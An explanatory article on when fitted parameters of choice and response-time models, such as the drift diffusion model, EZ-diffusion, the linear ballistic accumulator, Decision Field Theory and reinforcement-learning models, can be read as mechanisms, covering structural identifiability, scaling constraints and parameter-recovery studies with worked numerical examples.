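# Identifying mechanisms from the fitted parameters of choice and response-time models

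## What choice and response-time models measure, and what counts as a mechanism

Choice and response-time models describe mathematically which of two or more options a person or animal picks in a simple, fast decision, and how long the pick takes. Fitting one to data turns hundreds of key presses into a few numbers, such as the rate at which the decision-maker gathers evidence or the amount of evidence required before a response. The best known is the diffusion model, also called the drift diffusion model or diffusion decision model (DDM). In *The Drift Diffusion Model*, Krajbich (2026) traces it to Abraham Wald's 1945 statistical procedure for deciding between two hypotheses using noisy data. Krajbich credits the psychologist Roger Ratcliff with the 1978 version that made it useful for human data. Researchers have since applied it to perception, memory, ageing, depression and economic choice.

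Studies that use choice and response-time models typically explain behaviour in terms of mental processes, for example that older adults answer more slowly because they demand more evidence. Researchers estimate the parameters behind these explanations from behaviour alone. Inferring a changed process in the decision-maker from a changed parameter requires more support than a good fit.

### A two-choice task and its data

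In the random-dot motion task, a participant watches a field of moving dots. Some of the dots move together, either left or right, while the rest move in random directions. The participant presses one of two keys to report the common direction. Experimenters make the task harder by reducing the fraction of dots that move together. Each trial yields a choice and a response time. A few hundred trials give a proportion correct and two distributions of response times, one for correct answers and one for errors.

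Response-time distributions usually have a steep left side and a long right tail. Ratcliff and McKoon (2008), in *The Diffusion Decision Model*, observe that harder stimuli lower accuracy, raise the mean response time and stretch the distribution, but hardly change its shape. A model has to reproduce all of these patterns at once, as well as the speed of errors, which are slower than correct responses in some tasks and faster in others.

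Neither accuracy nor mean response time measures ability on its own, because people can answer faster by accepting more errors. Someone who answers faster and less accurately than another person may be worse at the task, or just as good but in more of a hurry. The main practical reason to fit a model is to separate these two possibilities.

### The diffusion model

The model has one moving quantity, X, the running balance of evidence for one response over the other. It changes from instant to instant according to

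dX = v dt + s dW

In a tiny interval dt, X moves by a steady amount v dt and by a random jolt s dW, which has mean zero and variance s² dt. X starts at z, between boundaries at 0 and a. The boundary that X reaches first determines the choice. The response time is the time X takes to get there plus a constant t0 for everything outside the decision. Because of the jolts, two trials with the same v can end at different times and at different boundaries, so the same equation produces both the spread of response times and the errors.

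| Symbol | Name | Role in the model | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| v | drift rate | average speed at which evidence accumulates | quality of the evidence, or skill in extracting it |
| a | threshold | distance between the two boundaries | caution |
| z | starting point | where accumulation begins | bias towards one response |
| t0 | non-decision time | part of the response time outside accumulation | time for perception and movement |
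| s | noise | variability of accumulation within a trial | none: researchers set it by convention, often to 0.1 or 1 |

The interpretations in the last column are less precise than the definitions. As Krajbich points out, drift rate reflects both the decision-maker's ability and how easy the options are to tell apart, so a low value can result from low ability or from options that are hard to distinguish. Non-decision time combines stages at the start and end of the trial. Interpreting the threshold as caution adds the assumption that the decision-maker chose it before the trial began to balance speed against accuracy.

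The model can separate these quantities because each affects the distributions differently. When drift rate falls, the slowest responses slow down far more than the fastest ones. According to Ratcliff and McKoon, the time by which 90% of responses have arrived increases about four times as much as the time by which 10% have. Moving the boundaries further apart also slows all responses, but the ratio is nearer 2 to 1, and accuracy rises, whereas a fall in drift rate lowers it. Bias can take two forms in the model. The starting point can be nearer one boundary, which shifts early and late responses alike, or every drift rate can be biased towards one response, which mostly affects the late ones.

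When the starting point is midway between the boundaries, the simple model predicts identical response-time distributions for correct answers and errors, which real data rarely show. The standard fix is to add between-trial variability, letting drift rate, starting point and non-decision time vary slightly and randomly around their averages from trial to trial. Variability in drift rate makes errors slower than correct answers, while variability in starting point makes them faster. This adds three parameters, one for the size of each kind of variability, for a total of seven in the full model.

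Ratcliff and McKoon also restrict the model to decisions that have a mean response time below roughly 1 to 1.5 seconds and are made in a single stage, which excludes multi-step reasoning.

### Three statistics in, three parameters out

Fitting the full model takes specialised software and a good many errors. A much simplified version, the EZ-diffusion model, dates from 2007 and needs only arithmetic. It omits between-trial variability and places the starting point exactly midway, at z = a/2, which leaves v, a and t0 as the unknowns. Chávez De la Peña and Vandekerckhove (2025), in *An EZ Bayesian hierarchical drift diffusion model for response time and accuracy*, write the model as three predictions, one each for the proportion correct P, the mean M and the variance V of the correct response times. They set s to 1. With s left in, and q as shorthand for exp(−va/s²), the predictions are

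P = 1 / (1 + q)

M = t0 + (a / 2v) × (1 − q) / (1 + q)

V = (a s² / 2v³) × (1 − 2(va/s²)q − q²) / (1 + q)²

Three equations in three unknowns can run backwards. Let L = ln(P / (1 − P)), the log odds of a correct answer. Then, for accuracy above one half,

v = s × [ L (L P² − L P + P − ½) / V ]^(1/4)

a = s² L / v

t0 = M − (a / 2v) × (2P − 1)

Suppose a participant has an accuracy of 0.802 and response times with a mean of 0.723 s and a variance of 0.112 s², and that s = 0.1. The log odds L is 1.399. The numerator inside the square brackets is 0.1117. Dividing it by 0.112 gives 0.998, whose fourth root is 0.999, and multiplying by s gives v = 0.10. The threshold is a = 0.01 × 1.399 / 0.10 = 0.14. The mean decision time is 0.70 × 0.604 = 0.42 s, and the rest of the mean response time is t0 = 0.30 s.

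Now suppose a second participant has an accuracy of 0.731, a mean response time of 0.531 s and a variance of 0.0344 s². This person is faster by almost two tenths of a second and wrong much more often. The same formulas give v = 0.10, a = 0.10 and t0 = 0.30 s. On this analysis, the two people extract evidence equally well, but the second responds after gathering less of it.

The mean response time enters only in the last line. Drift rate and threshold come entirely from accuracy and variance, so adding a tenth of a second to every response would change only the non-decision time, t0. This makes the method easy to use but rather sensitive to distortions in the variance. *Comparing Eight Parameter Estimation Methods for the Ratcliff Diffusion Model* recounts Ratcliff's objection that lapses of attention and fast guesses can distort the variance badly, and the worked example supports him. If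 the first participant has 100 correct responses and daydreaming produces one more that takes 5 seconds, the variance rises to about 0.29. With accuracy held at 0.802, drift rate drops to 0.079, the threshold rises to 0.178 and non-decision time falls to 0.08 s, which is too short for anyone to see a stimulus and press a key. Most researchers would discard a 5-second response before fitting, but a lapse of 1.5 seconds is harder to spot.

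Units are another source of error. *The EZ-Diffusion Model*, a web page that does the calculation, notes that converting from milliseconds to seconds requires dividing the mean by a thousand but the variance by a million.

Lifting the restriction on the starting point requires more data. Three statistics cannot determine four unknowns, so a later extension adds a fourth statistic, the mean response time of errors, as *Sequential Effects on Reaction Time Distributions* explains.

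### Other models of the same data

Other models produce much the same behaviour as the diffusion model through different internal steps. Boag, Innes and colleagues (2025), in *An Expert Guide to Planning Experimental Tasks For Evidence-Accumulation Modeling*, sort the common models into two families. In relative-evidence models, such as the diffusion model, a single total tracks the difference in evidence between the options. In racing models, each option has its own accumulator, and the first to reach its threshold determines the choice.

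The linear ballistic accumulator (LBA) is the simplest of the racing models. In *The simplest complete model of choice response time*, Brown and Heathcote (2008) gave each accumulator a head start k and a speed d, both drawn at random on every trial. The accumulator then climbs in a straight line to the threshold b, with no randomness within the trial, so its finishing time is (b − k)/d. An error occurs when the wrong accumulator finishes first because it happened to start high or climb fast. Brown and Heathcote showed that the model could describe the data of five earlier experiments, including the relative speed of correct and wrong answers. It also extends to any number of options.

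The Ornstein-Uhlenbeck model is the diffusion model with one extra term, so that the current total affects its own rate of change:

dX = (v + λX) dt + s dW

If λ is negative, the total leaks, so evidence from early in the trial has partly faded by the end. If λ is positive, the total is pushed away from the middle, so early evidence has the most influence. If λ is 0, the model is the DDM.

The leaky competing accumulator (LCA) has separate accumulators that leak and that also suppress one another. Its authors, Marius Usher and James McClelland, wanted something closer to what populations of neurons do. Zhang (2012), in *The Effects of Evidence Bounds on Decision-Making*, gives a simplified version for two options, where k is now the rate of leak and w the strength of the inhibition:

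dY₁ = (μ₁ − kY₁ − wY₂) dt + σ dW₁

dY₂ = (μ₂ − kY₂ − wY₁) dt + σ dW₂

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average inputs for the two options and σ is the noise in each accumulator. Subtracting the second line from the first gives an equation for the difference X = Y₁ − Y₂. Its drift is (μ₁ − μ₂) + (w − k)X, which is the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck model with λ = w − k. If leak and inhibition are equal, λ is zero and the difference follows a plain diffusion. The match in behaviour is approximate because each accumulator in the LCA has to reach a boundary separately. Zhang notes that the reduction holds when leak and inhibition are both large compared with the noise. Within that range, a system with equally strong leak and inhibition behaves almost exactly like a system with neither.

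### Four questions about a fitted parameter

Suppose an experimenter tells the first participant to hurry. In the new fit, a falls from 0.14 to 0.10, while v and t0 do not change. The experimenter wants to claim that the instruction lowered the participant's threshold. That claim could be wrong in four ways, and checking for one gives little information about the others.

A model is structurally identifiable if unlimited data would determine its parameters. This is a property of the model's equations, so researchers can study it before collecting data. The EZ formulas meet this condition because each admissible set of accuracy, mean and variance corresponds to exactly one set of v, a and t0. This holds only because s is fixed. At s = 1, the first participant's values become v = 1.0 and a = 1.4, and the predictions are exactly the same.

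Even when a model is identifiable in theory, the available data can leave its parameter estimates too imprecise to distinguish a real change from chance. With 100 trials, an accuracy of 0.802 has a standard error of about four percentage points. With the same response-time variance, the estimated drift rate would have been 0.085 if accuracy had been 0.76, and 0.115 if it had been 0.84. Sampling error in the variance adds further uncertainty. The usual test is to simulate data from known parameter values and check whether fitting the model recovers them.

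Boag and colleagues are fairly relaxed about whether a rival model would fit as well, because the two families have similar core parameters, which researchers interpret in similar ways, and often lead to the same substantive conclusions. If the effect of the instruction also appears in the threshold of an LBA fit, the experimenter's claim is safer. But this agreement supports only what the models have in common. Evidence fluctuates from moment to moment in the DDM but not in the LBA, so when both fit equally well, the data support a lower threshold but don't show whether accumulation is noisy.

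Does the parameter correspond to a process in the system? For the sentence to be literally true, the participant must have some limit that the accumulating evidence reaches, that stays at one level through the trial, and that the instruction moved. Support for this has to come at least partly from outside the fit, for instance from experiments that should change one parameter and no other, from recordings of neurons, or from examining the system's internals where possible.

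EZ estimates are identifiable and easy to compute even when the decision-maker works quite differently from the model. Behaviour can also barely constrain a real feature of the system. In an LCA with balanced inhibition (w) and leak (k), the equation for the difference between the accumulators depends on them only through w − k, so choices and response times carry little information about the size of either.

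### Instruments and theories

Researchers use these models for two purposes, and how much each of the four questions matters depends on the purpose. Chávez De la Peña and Vandekerckhove describe the DDM as a process model when it serves as a theory of how the decision comes about. They call it a measurement model when it serves as a tractable tool for measuring differences between people or conditions and relating those measurements to other variables.

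Ratcliff and McKoon present the diffusion model as a theory, calling it "a model of the cognitive processes involved in simple two-choice decisions". They argue that because it describes the data accurately, its parameters represent components of processing. But an accurate description shows only that the data are compatible with those components, and the linear ballistic accumulator (LBA) also describes the data accurately with a different set. Ratcliff and McKoon also cite experiments in which stimulus difficulty changed drift rate and instructions changed the threshold, which is much more direct evidence of what a parameter represents.

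A model can be useful even if it describes the process incorrectly. According to Chávez De la Peña and Vandekerckhove, *The EZ diffusion model provides a powerful test of simple empirical effects* reports simulations in which researchers generated data from the full seven-parameter model, then tested for the planted effects with both that model and EZ. EZ detected the effects with high power, even though it omits the full model's between-trial variability. This is probably because the full model has too many parameters to estimate well from a small data set. Similarly, Chávez De la Peña and Vandekerckhove's own method gives biased estimates of some parameters but recovers well the regression weights that link drift rate to an outside predictor. That bias is acceptable when testing whether drift rate rises with age, but not when measuring how fast a particular person accumulates evidence.

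This is also why Brown and Heathcote do not reject EZ for failing to explain why errors are faster or slower than correct answers. That failure would rule it out as a complete theory, but they consider it a descriptive model. They hold their own model, the LBA, to the standard of a complete theory.

The difficulty is that the parameters have the same names in both uses. *Attention Networks in Deaf Youth* applies the EZ formulas to a flanker task, in which the participant responds to a central arrow and ignores the arrows beside it. Each flanker condition had a median of 39 to 40 usable trials per participant, and the formulas produced finite estimates for every participant in every condition. The study describes drift rate as an index of the efficiency of evidence accumulation and the threshold as an index of caution. These parameters may be adequate summaries of performance. But according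 to Boag and colleagues, the standard models assume that the stimulus supplies a constant input throughout the trial. In a flanker task, the distracting arrows may well dominate early and the target later, in which case there is no single drift rate to measure. The finite estimates do not show that the assumption held, because the formulas convert almost any accuracy, mean response time and response-time variance into parameters, whatever process produced the data.

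Researchers who call the model an instrument still need evidence about the process, because reporting a difference in the parameter *a* as a difference in caution is already a claim about what *a* responds to. Chávez De la Peña and Vandekerckhove say that diffusion parameters behave as their names suggest in a wide variety of settings, but they cite two studies that found exceptions.

### Mechanisms at two levels

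A mechanism here means the process inside the system that produces the behaviour, and a claim about one has to specify its level. An algorithmic claim describes the quantities that the system computes and the rule by which it stops. An example is "The participant keeps a running total of the difference in evidence and responds when the total reaches a fixed value." This could be equally true of a brain or a computer program. A claim about the neural circuit describes which cells carry the total, how their connections sustain it, and what ends the process.

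The best-known evidence that the two levels correspond comes from recordings in monkeys, where neural firing looked like drift towards a threshold. While the monkeys judged moving dots, firing in the lateral intraparietal area, a region that helps to direct eye movements, rose faster when the motion was stronger. Zhang reports that about 80 milliseconds before the eyes moved, firing had reached much the same level regardless of the motion's strength.

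It does not identify the circuit, though. Krajbich describes a continuing debate over whether single neurons accumulate evidence or only the combined activity of many does, and Zhang argues that the DDM and the LBA are too abstract to explain the slow climb in firing, which requires models built from individual neurons. The algebra of the LCA shows that a balanced circuit of leaky, mutually inhibiting populations and a circuit that holds its total without leaking can both implement the diffusion algorithm, so one would expect the DDM to fit behaviour well in either case.

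Even a change in the threshold, the parameter with the most natural translation into neurons, can correspond to two different neural changes. In a racing model, response time depends on the distance between where the accumulators start and where they stop. An instruction to hurry could lower the firing rate at which the circuit commits to a response, or it could raise the resting activity of every accumulator by the same amount and leave the stopping point alone. The LBA's formula, (b − k)/d, gives exactly the same response times and choices for both. At the level of the algorithm, both are a drop in the evidence required, so the experimenter's claim about the hurried participant can be true in either case, but as a claim about neurons it would be true of only one of the two circuits.

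## Whether the data can fix the parameters in principle

No matter how many choices and response times are collected, they cannot show whether hurrying lowers a circuit's stopping point or raises its resting activity. A formal definition of structural identifiability makes such ambiguities easier to find in a model's equations.

Let θ be a full set of parameter values and P(θ) the probabilities the model then gives to every possible observation. The model is structurally identifiable if P(θ) = P(θ′) implies θ = θ′, meaning that two different sets of values never predict exactly the same data. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) frames the same condition as whether the map from parameters to predictions has an inverse. The EZ formulas are such an inverse.

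Whether a model meets the condition depends on what the experimenter varies and records. In the learning model from *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model* (2026), a student's knowledge of a topic grows with practice and decays at a forgetting rate Λ. Under steady practice it settles at G/(G + Λ), where G is the gain from practice. A gain of 0.3 with a forgetting rate of 0.1 gives 0.75, and so does a gain of 0.6 with a forgetting rate of 0.2. Fitting the model to data from students who practise constantly can still produce a forgetting rate, but it may only reflect how hard the topic is. Recording knowledge as students start or stop practising would help, because it changes twice as fast under the second pair of values.

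### The missing unit of evidence

The diffusion model fails the condition unless researchers fix one of its parameters. To see why, multiply the evidence total X by any positive constant c and call the result Y. Then

dY = cv dt + cs dW

Y starts at cz, reaches ca when X reaches a, and reaches 0 when X does. On every trial, therefore, the two processes end in the same choice at the same time, and adding t0 to both gives the same response time. The values (v, a, z, s, t0) and (cv, ca, cz, cs, t0) predict identical data for every c. In the full model, the between-trial variability of drift rate and starting point must also be multiplied by c. Non-decision time and its variability do not change, because they are measured in seconds.

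Fudenberg, Newey and colleagues (2019), in *Testing the Drift-Diffusion Model*, prove the result by dividing everything by the noise. Donkin, Brown and Heathcote (2009), in *The overconstraint of response time models*, point out that all evidence-accumulation models share this scaling property. Behavioural data don't determine a unit of evidence, so researchers have to choose one. DDM users fix the noise, and *Divide-and-Conquer* (2026), a paper on Bayesian fitting of the model, still sets it to 1. LBA users usually make the average drift rates of the two accumulators sum to 1. Setting the threshold to 1 would work just as well mathematically.

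The convention of fixing s is harmless when describing a single condition, but using the same value in two conditions assumes that the noise did not change between them. Suppose the first participant, with v = 0.10, a = 0.14 and s = 0.10, returns after a bad night's sleep, and only the noise has changed, rising to 0.125. Accuracy falls from 0.802 to 0.710, the mean response time from 0.723 s to 0.594 s, and the variance from 0.112 s² to 0.056 s². A fit with s fixed at 0.10 multiplies the true v and a by 0.10/0.125 = 0.8, giving v = 0.08 and a = 0.112, and leaves t0 at 0.30 s. The researcher would wrongly report poorer evidence and less caution.

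Both v and a fell by 20%. The matching falls are a reason to suspect noise, but a real 20% fall in both parameters would produce exactly the same data.

With s fixed, is anything else left undetermined? Fudenberg and colleagues prove that nothing is, for a process that starts midway between the boundaries, has a drift rate other than zero and has no non-decision time. Their proof even lets the threshold vary over the trial. In the notation used here, if P(t) is the proportion of responses at time t that favour the more popular option, the threshold at that time is

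a(t) = s² ln(P(t) / (1 − P(t))) / v

When the threshold is constant, accuracy P, its log odds L and the mean decision time T give the drift rate:

v² = s² L(2P − 1) / (2T)

For the first participant, L = 1.4, P = 0.802 and T = 0.42 s, which again gives v = 0.10. Like the EZ formulas, these formulas give values whatever process generated the data. Testing the model requires checking whether those values also reproduce the whole distribution of decision times. The theorem does not cover non-decision time, which can trade off against a collapsing threshold.

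### What choices alone leave open

Many data sets record what people chose but not how long they took. In the EZ equations, accuracy depends on the parameters only through va/s², so with s fixed, choices determine only the product va. A participant with v = 0.10 and a = 0.14 is right on 80.2% of trials, and so is one with v = 0.20 and a = 0.07, who gathers evidence twice as fast and needs half as much of it to respond. Recording more choices would give a more precise estimate of va but would not separate v from a.

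The two participants differ clearly in mean decision time, at about 0.42 s for the first and 0.11 s for the second. But experimenters observe response times, which include the non-decision time t0. If the second participant's t0 were 0.62 s instead of 0.30 s, the two would have the same mean response time as well as the same accuracy. The variance would still distinguish them, at 0.112 s² for the first and 0.007 s² for the second, a ratio of 16 to 1.

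Choices can support a narrower claim. If the threshold and noise are the same for easy and hard stimuli, the ratio of the two log odds equals the ratio of the two drift rates. A researcher could then say, for example, that evidence accumulates half as fast for the hard stimuli, without knowing either rate.

### Decision Field Theory and the probit model

Decision Field Theory, which Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend introduced in the early 1990s, describes choices between options with several attributes, such as a cheap slow route and an expensive fast one. In the model, attention shifts between the attributes, and the decision-maker updates a preference for every option at each step. A memory parameter controls how much of the old preference decays at each step, a sensitivity parameter controls how strongly similar options compete, and a timestep parameter sets the number of updates. Researchers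 often interpret these parameters as features of deliberation, but many researchers fit the model only to final choices.

Szép, van Cranenburgh and Chorus (2022), in *Decision Field Theory*, asked what such data can determine. They compared the theory with the probit model, a standard tool in economics that gives each option a utility with normally distributed error and predicts that people pick the highest. Preferences in Decision Field Theory are also normally distributed, and the two models coincide in four cases:

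- there is only one timestep
- sensitivity is so high that the options stop influencing one another
- memory does not decay
- there are only two options

The matching probit model is unusual because its error variances and covariances change with the attributes on offer. Even so, the match let Szép and colleagues use an established method. They worked out which variances and covariances of the utility differences can be determined from the choices, then checked whether the psychological parameters could be calculated from those. In an ordinary probit model, multiplying all utilities by k and all variances by k² does not change the choices, so the choices cannot fix the scale. Decision Field Theory avoids this problem because its attribute weights must add up to 1.

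The trouble comes in the high-sensitivity case. Suppose each step keeps a fraction r of the existing preference and adds fresh input with mean m and variance σ². After t steps, the mean preference is m(1 − rᵗ)/(1 − r), and its variance is σ²(1 − r²ᵗ)/(1 − r²). Choices depend on the mean relative to the spread, so r and t matter only through the variance divided by the squared mean, which is proportional to

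K = (1 − r)(1 + rᵗ) / ((1 + r)(1 − rᵗ))

Many pairs of r and t give the same K. With perfect memory, K is 1/t, so every high-sensitivity model has the same K as a perfect-memory model with fewer steps. Szép and colleagues confirmed that the variances and covariances cannot determine all three unknown parameters. They calculated how these statistics respond to small changes in each parameter and found only two independent kinds of response.

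They then took a published model of Swiss route choices, with a memory decay of 0.1835 and about 112 timesteps. Cutting the decay to 0.09 and the timesteps to 10.7 kept the predicted probabilities within one percentage point of the original for 3,380 of 3,492 data points. Setting the decay to zero, with 9.9 timesteps, did the same for 3,373. The model therefore made nearly the same predictions with long deliberation and memory decay as with short deliberation and no decay. The match was not exact because sensitivity was high but finite, and the exceptions were mostly choices between very similar options.

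Szép and colleagues found the parameters of decision field theory identifiable with one timestep or with no decay. They also found no theoretical obstacle with two options, provided the distance between them varies across the data. They describe the failure at high sensitivity as mainly an empirical problem, because it arises when the sensitivity estimate happens to come out high. The remedies they list include assuming perfect memory, assuming that people deliberate until their preferences settle, and adding an initial preference. A fourth, rescaling the attributes, may keep the sensitivity estimate from becoming too high. Each remedy can lead to a different account of how people decide, so someone who wants to interpret the memory parameter cannot choose one just because it is convenient. Where possible, it is better to collect other data as well as choices. *An integrated choice and response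 time decision field theory model*, by Hancock, Hess and colleagues, adds response times to the model.

### Reward sensitivity and inverse temperature

Reinforcement-learning models describe how people learn from rewards over repeated choices. In a common version, the learner keeps a value V for each option and, after choosing it and receiving a reward r, replaces V with

V + α(ρr − V)

The learning rate α sets how far each outcome moves the value, and the reward sensitivity ρ is how much a unit of reward is worth to the person. With two options, the probability of choosing the first is

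1 / (1 + exp(−β(V₁ − V₂)))

Here β is the inverse temperature. When it is high, people nearly always choose the option they value more, and when it is low their choices are more random.

If values are measured in units of ρ, so that U = V/ρ, the update becomes U + α(r − U), which doesn't contain ρ, and β(V₁ − V₂) becomes βρ(U₁ − U₂). Choices therefore depend on β and ρ only through their product, as long as values start at zero or their starting points also scale with ρ. For example, suppose α = 0.2 and the first option has given one reward of 1. A person with ρ = 3 and β = 2 reaches V₁ = 0.6, and one with ρ = 1 and β = 6 reaches V₁ = 0.2. For both, βV₁ = 1.2 and the probability of choosing that option next is 0.77. Given the same choices and rewards, their choice probabilities will also match on every later trial. Van Maanen and Miletić (2020), in *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations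 in unidentified cognitive models*, make the same argument and note that the learning rate remains identifiable. They print the combination of β and ρ as a ratio, but their learning rule gives the product.

The redundancy affects clinical interpretation. In *Mapping anhedonia onto reinforcement learning*, Huys, Pizzagalli and colleagues (2013) analysed 392 sessions of a reward task to test whether anhedonia, a reduced capacity for pleasure, goes with lower reward sensitivity (ρ) or slower learning. They concluded that depression and anhedonia mainly lowered reward sensitivity. Their model has no separate inverse temperature, so in its simplest form a lower ρ could equally mean more random choice. But the full model also gives a weight to the task instructions, which a general rise in randomness would shrink too. Comparing the changes in ρ and the instruction weight therefore offers a partial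 check, provided that anhedonia doesn't affect how closely people try to follow the instructions.

Other studies handle the problem by convention. *Associability-modulated loss learning is increased in posttraumatic stress disorder* first estimates β without the reward sensitivity ρ, then fixes β at the group average and estimates ρ. Fixing β this way assumes that everyone's choices are equally random. *Sample size matters when estimating test–retest reliability of behaviour* fits one family of models with β and another with ρ. The redundancy persists when researchers infer a whole reward function from behaviour. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) notes that rescaling the rewards and changing the noise to match can produce the same observations.

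### Constraints across conditions

Researchers can fix s in only one condition and estimate it in the others if they assume that something else stayed the same. Suppose a participant has v = 0.10 and a = 0.14 in the first condition, with s set to 0.10. The second condition's data determine only the ratios v/s and a/s, plus t0. The table shows the fitted values for the second condition under three constraints, when the true change was in noise, threshold or drift rate.

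| Held equal across conditions | Noise really rose to 0.125 | Threshold really fell to 0.10 | Drift rate really fell to 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| noise | v = 0.08, a = 0.112, s = 0.10 | v = 0.10, a = 0.10, s = 0.10 | v = 0.08, a = 0.14, s = 0.10 |
| threshold | v = 0.10, a = 0.14, s = 0.125 | v = 0.14, a = 0.14, s = 0.14 | v = 0.08, a = 0.14, s = 0.10 |
| drift rate | v = 0.10, a = 0.14, s = 0.125 | v = 0.10, a = 0.10, s = 0.10 | v = 0.10, a = 0.175, s = 0.125 |

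All the entries in a column fit equally well. The interpretation is wrong when the constraint holds constant the parameter that changed. In the middle column, for example, a hurried participant appears to have better evidence and more noise because the threshold is assumed constant.

The design of the experiment has to justify the constraint. When easy and hard stimuli appear in random order, it is reasonable to assume a constant threshold, because people cannot know the difficulty in advance and, Ratcliff argues, need time and effort to change their threshold. That assumption would be poor if one condition stressed speed and the other accuracy. A constant drift rate would then be more plausible, though this assumes that hurrying does not affect the quality of the evidence.

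When researchers fit data from experiments that vary difficulty, they usually hold both threshold and noise constant. Donkin and colleagues argue that this is one more assumption than the model needs, and that it can be tested. They refitted data from a detection task with five levels of contrast, in which the fastest tenth of correct responses slowed by 87 milliseconds from the easiest level to the hardest. The usual shift is 30 milliseconds at most, and the standard diffusion model could not reproduce the larger one. They then fixed the noise parameter, s, at 1 for the highest contrast only and estimated it for the other four. The estimate fell to 0.79 at the lowest contrast, and the fit improved by far more than was needed to justify the four extra parameters.

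The result is good evidence that something besides drift rate varied with contrast, but weaker evidence that it was noise. In the simple model, letting the threshold vary with contrast while fixing noise would fit exactly as well as the reverse, so the case for noise depends on the random order of the stimuli. Neural recordings might provide a separate estimate of noise.

Comparisons between people are harder to defend, since no experimental design makes two people equally noisy. Van Maanen and Miletić reanalysed an experiment that related LBA parameters to how precisely people reproduced a time interval. With the variability of the correct accumulator's drift rate fixed, precise timers had higher thresholds. With the threshold fixed instead, they accumulated evidence for the wrong answer more slowly. The first result suggests that precise timers are more cautious and the second that they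 are better able to suppress irrelevant information, although both describe the same fit. *On the relation between the (censored) shifted Wald and the Wiener distribution* (2015) gives an example with three invented people in which a condition alters only their starting points. It shows that an inappropriate constraint on the diffusion model can also distort comparisons of drift rate and caution.

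Van Maanen and Miletić recommend reporting each parameter with its unit, for instance a threshold per unit of noise. Researchers can then make claims about that ratio without assuming that people are equally noisy. They also suggest fitting everyone together and fixing only the group's average noise, so that noise can differ between individuals. But each person's data still determine only ratios, so the estimated differences in noise depend heavily on the distribution the researcher assumes for the group.

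## Whether simulated parameters can be recovered from realistic data

Even a structurally identifiable model can give poor estimates from the few hundred trials that most participants complete. Researchers measure how poor the estimates are with a parameter-recovery study, in which they simulate data from known parameter values, fit the model to those data and compare the estimates with the known values.

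### Running a recovery study

The true parameter values used in a simulation should resemble those of real participants, because recovery can be good in one part of the parameter range and bad in another. In *Parameter identifiability in evidence-accumulation models*, Lüken, Heathcote and colleagues (2025) sampled the true values from distributions fitted to estimates from 17 published experiments. They also discarded simulated data sets with implausible response times, such as a mean below 0.4 s or above 2.5 s.

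The rest of the simulation should match the planned experiment in its conditions, number of trials, rule for excluding outliers and restrictions on which parameters may differ between conditions. The number of trials matters because good recovery from 1,200 trials does not show that the parameters can be recovered from 150.

Researchers repeat the simulation and the fit many times, then compare the estimates with the true values. Suppose the true threshold is 0.14 in every simulated data set, and the estimates average 0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.02. The bias, or average error, is 0.01. The root mean squared error combines the bias and the standard deviation, and is √(0.01² + 0.02²) ≈ 0.022.

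Errors in different parameters can also be correlated. If the threshold and drift rate tend to be overestimated in the same data sets, the two parameters are trading off. When this happens, a study may find both parameters higher in one group than in another because of a single error. Plotting each parameter's estimates separately will not reveal this, so the errors have to be compared with each other.

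### What a high correlation can hide

Papers often summarise recovery by the correlation between true and estimated values, which does not measure bias. If every estimate were one and a half times the true value, the correlation would still be 1.

A high correlation between true and fitted values can also hide the effect of one parameter on the estimate of another. Suppose thresholds vary between people with a standard deviation of 0.04, drift rates vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the fitted threshold equals the true threshold plus 0.3 times the person's deviation from the average drift rate. True and fitted thresholds then correlate at 0.94, which most researchers would consider excellent. But if patients had the same thresholds as controls and a drift rate 0.05 lower, their fitted thresholds would be 0.015 lower on average. The researcher would report that the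 patients were less cautious, when only their evidence was poorer. Plotting the error in the fitted threshold against the true drift rate would reveal the problem.

The correlation also depends on the range of true values. In one of the simulations by Lüken and colleagues, participants performed at chance, so all the true drift rates lay between 0.005 and 0.05 (with s = 1). The correlation for drift rate was −0.09 with 150 trials, mainly because the true values hardly differed. When a researcher simulates people whose true values vary unrealistically widely, the correlation is high even though the estimates are too imprecise to distinguish two real participants.

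### Tasks with few errors

Many experiments use tasks that participants find easy, which leaves few errors to analyse. A difference of only two errors can then noticeably change the EZ estimates. For example, two people might each complete 200 trials with the same mean and variance of response times, one making four errors and the other two. Their accuracies are 0.98 and 0.99, and the log odds L are 3.89 and 4.60. The second person's estimated drift rate v is about 7% higher, and the estimated threshold a is about 11% higher. If the variance is 0.04 s² and the scaling parameter s is 0.1, v is 0.250 for the first person and 0.267 for the second, and a is 0.155 and 0.172.

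Two errors could easily be luck. Among people whose true error rate is 2%, almost one in four will make two errors or fewer in 200 trials. About one in 57 will make none, in which case L is infinite and the formulas give no estimate. A common fix is to count zero errors as half an error. Compared with the expected four errors, this raises v by 16% and a by 32%, so the estimates depend heavily on the convention used.

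At a 20% error rate, similar luck would mean about 34 errors instead of 40. The estimated drift rate would then rise by 12%, but the threshold by only 2%. In these formulas, having few errors mainly makes the threshold estimate less reliable, and it causes chance variation in accuracy to move both estimates in the same direction.

Lüken and colleagues examined the problem in versions of the diffusion model and the linear ballistic accumulator (LBA) that include between-trial variability. Their basic simulation covered ten error rates from 0 to 50%. They generated 100 data sets for each combination of model, error rate and number of trials, then fitted each data set separately with Bayesian methods. The table gives some of the correlations between true and estimated parameter values. For the LBA, the drift rate is that of the correct accumulator, and the threshold is measured from the highest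 possible starting point.

| Trials | Error rate | DDM drift rate | DDM threshold | DDM ratio v/a | LBA drift rate | LBA threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0% | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| 150 | 5% | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| 150 | 15% | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| 1,200 | 0% | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| 1,200 | 5% | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
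| 1,200 | 15% | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.95 |

Bias and root mean squared error support the same conclusion as the correlations. With 150 trials, the fits increasingly overestimated the DDM's drift rate and threshold as response errors became rarer, and the root mean squared error fell steeply as the response error rate rose from 0 to 5%. The fits recovered the starting point and non-decision time much better. Recovery was worse overall for the LBA than for the DDM, in line with *Parameter recovery, bias and standard errors in the linear ballistic accumulator model* (2017), which reports good recovery in large samples and potentially large bias in small ones.

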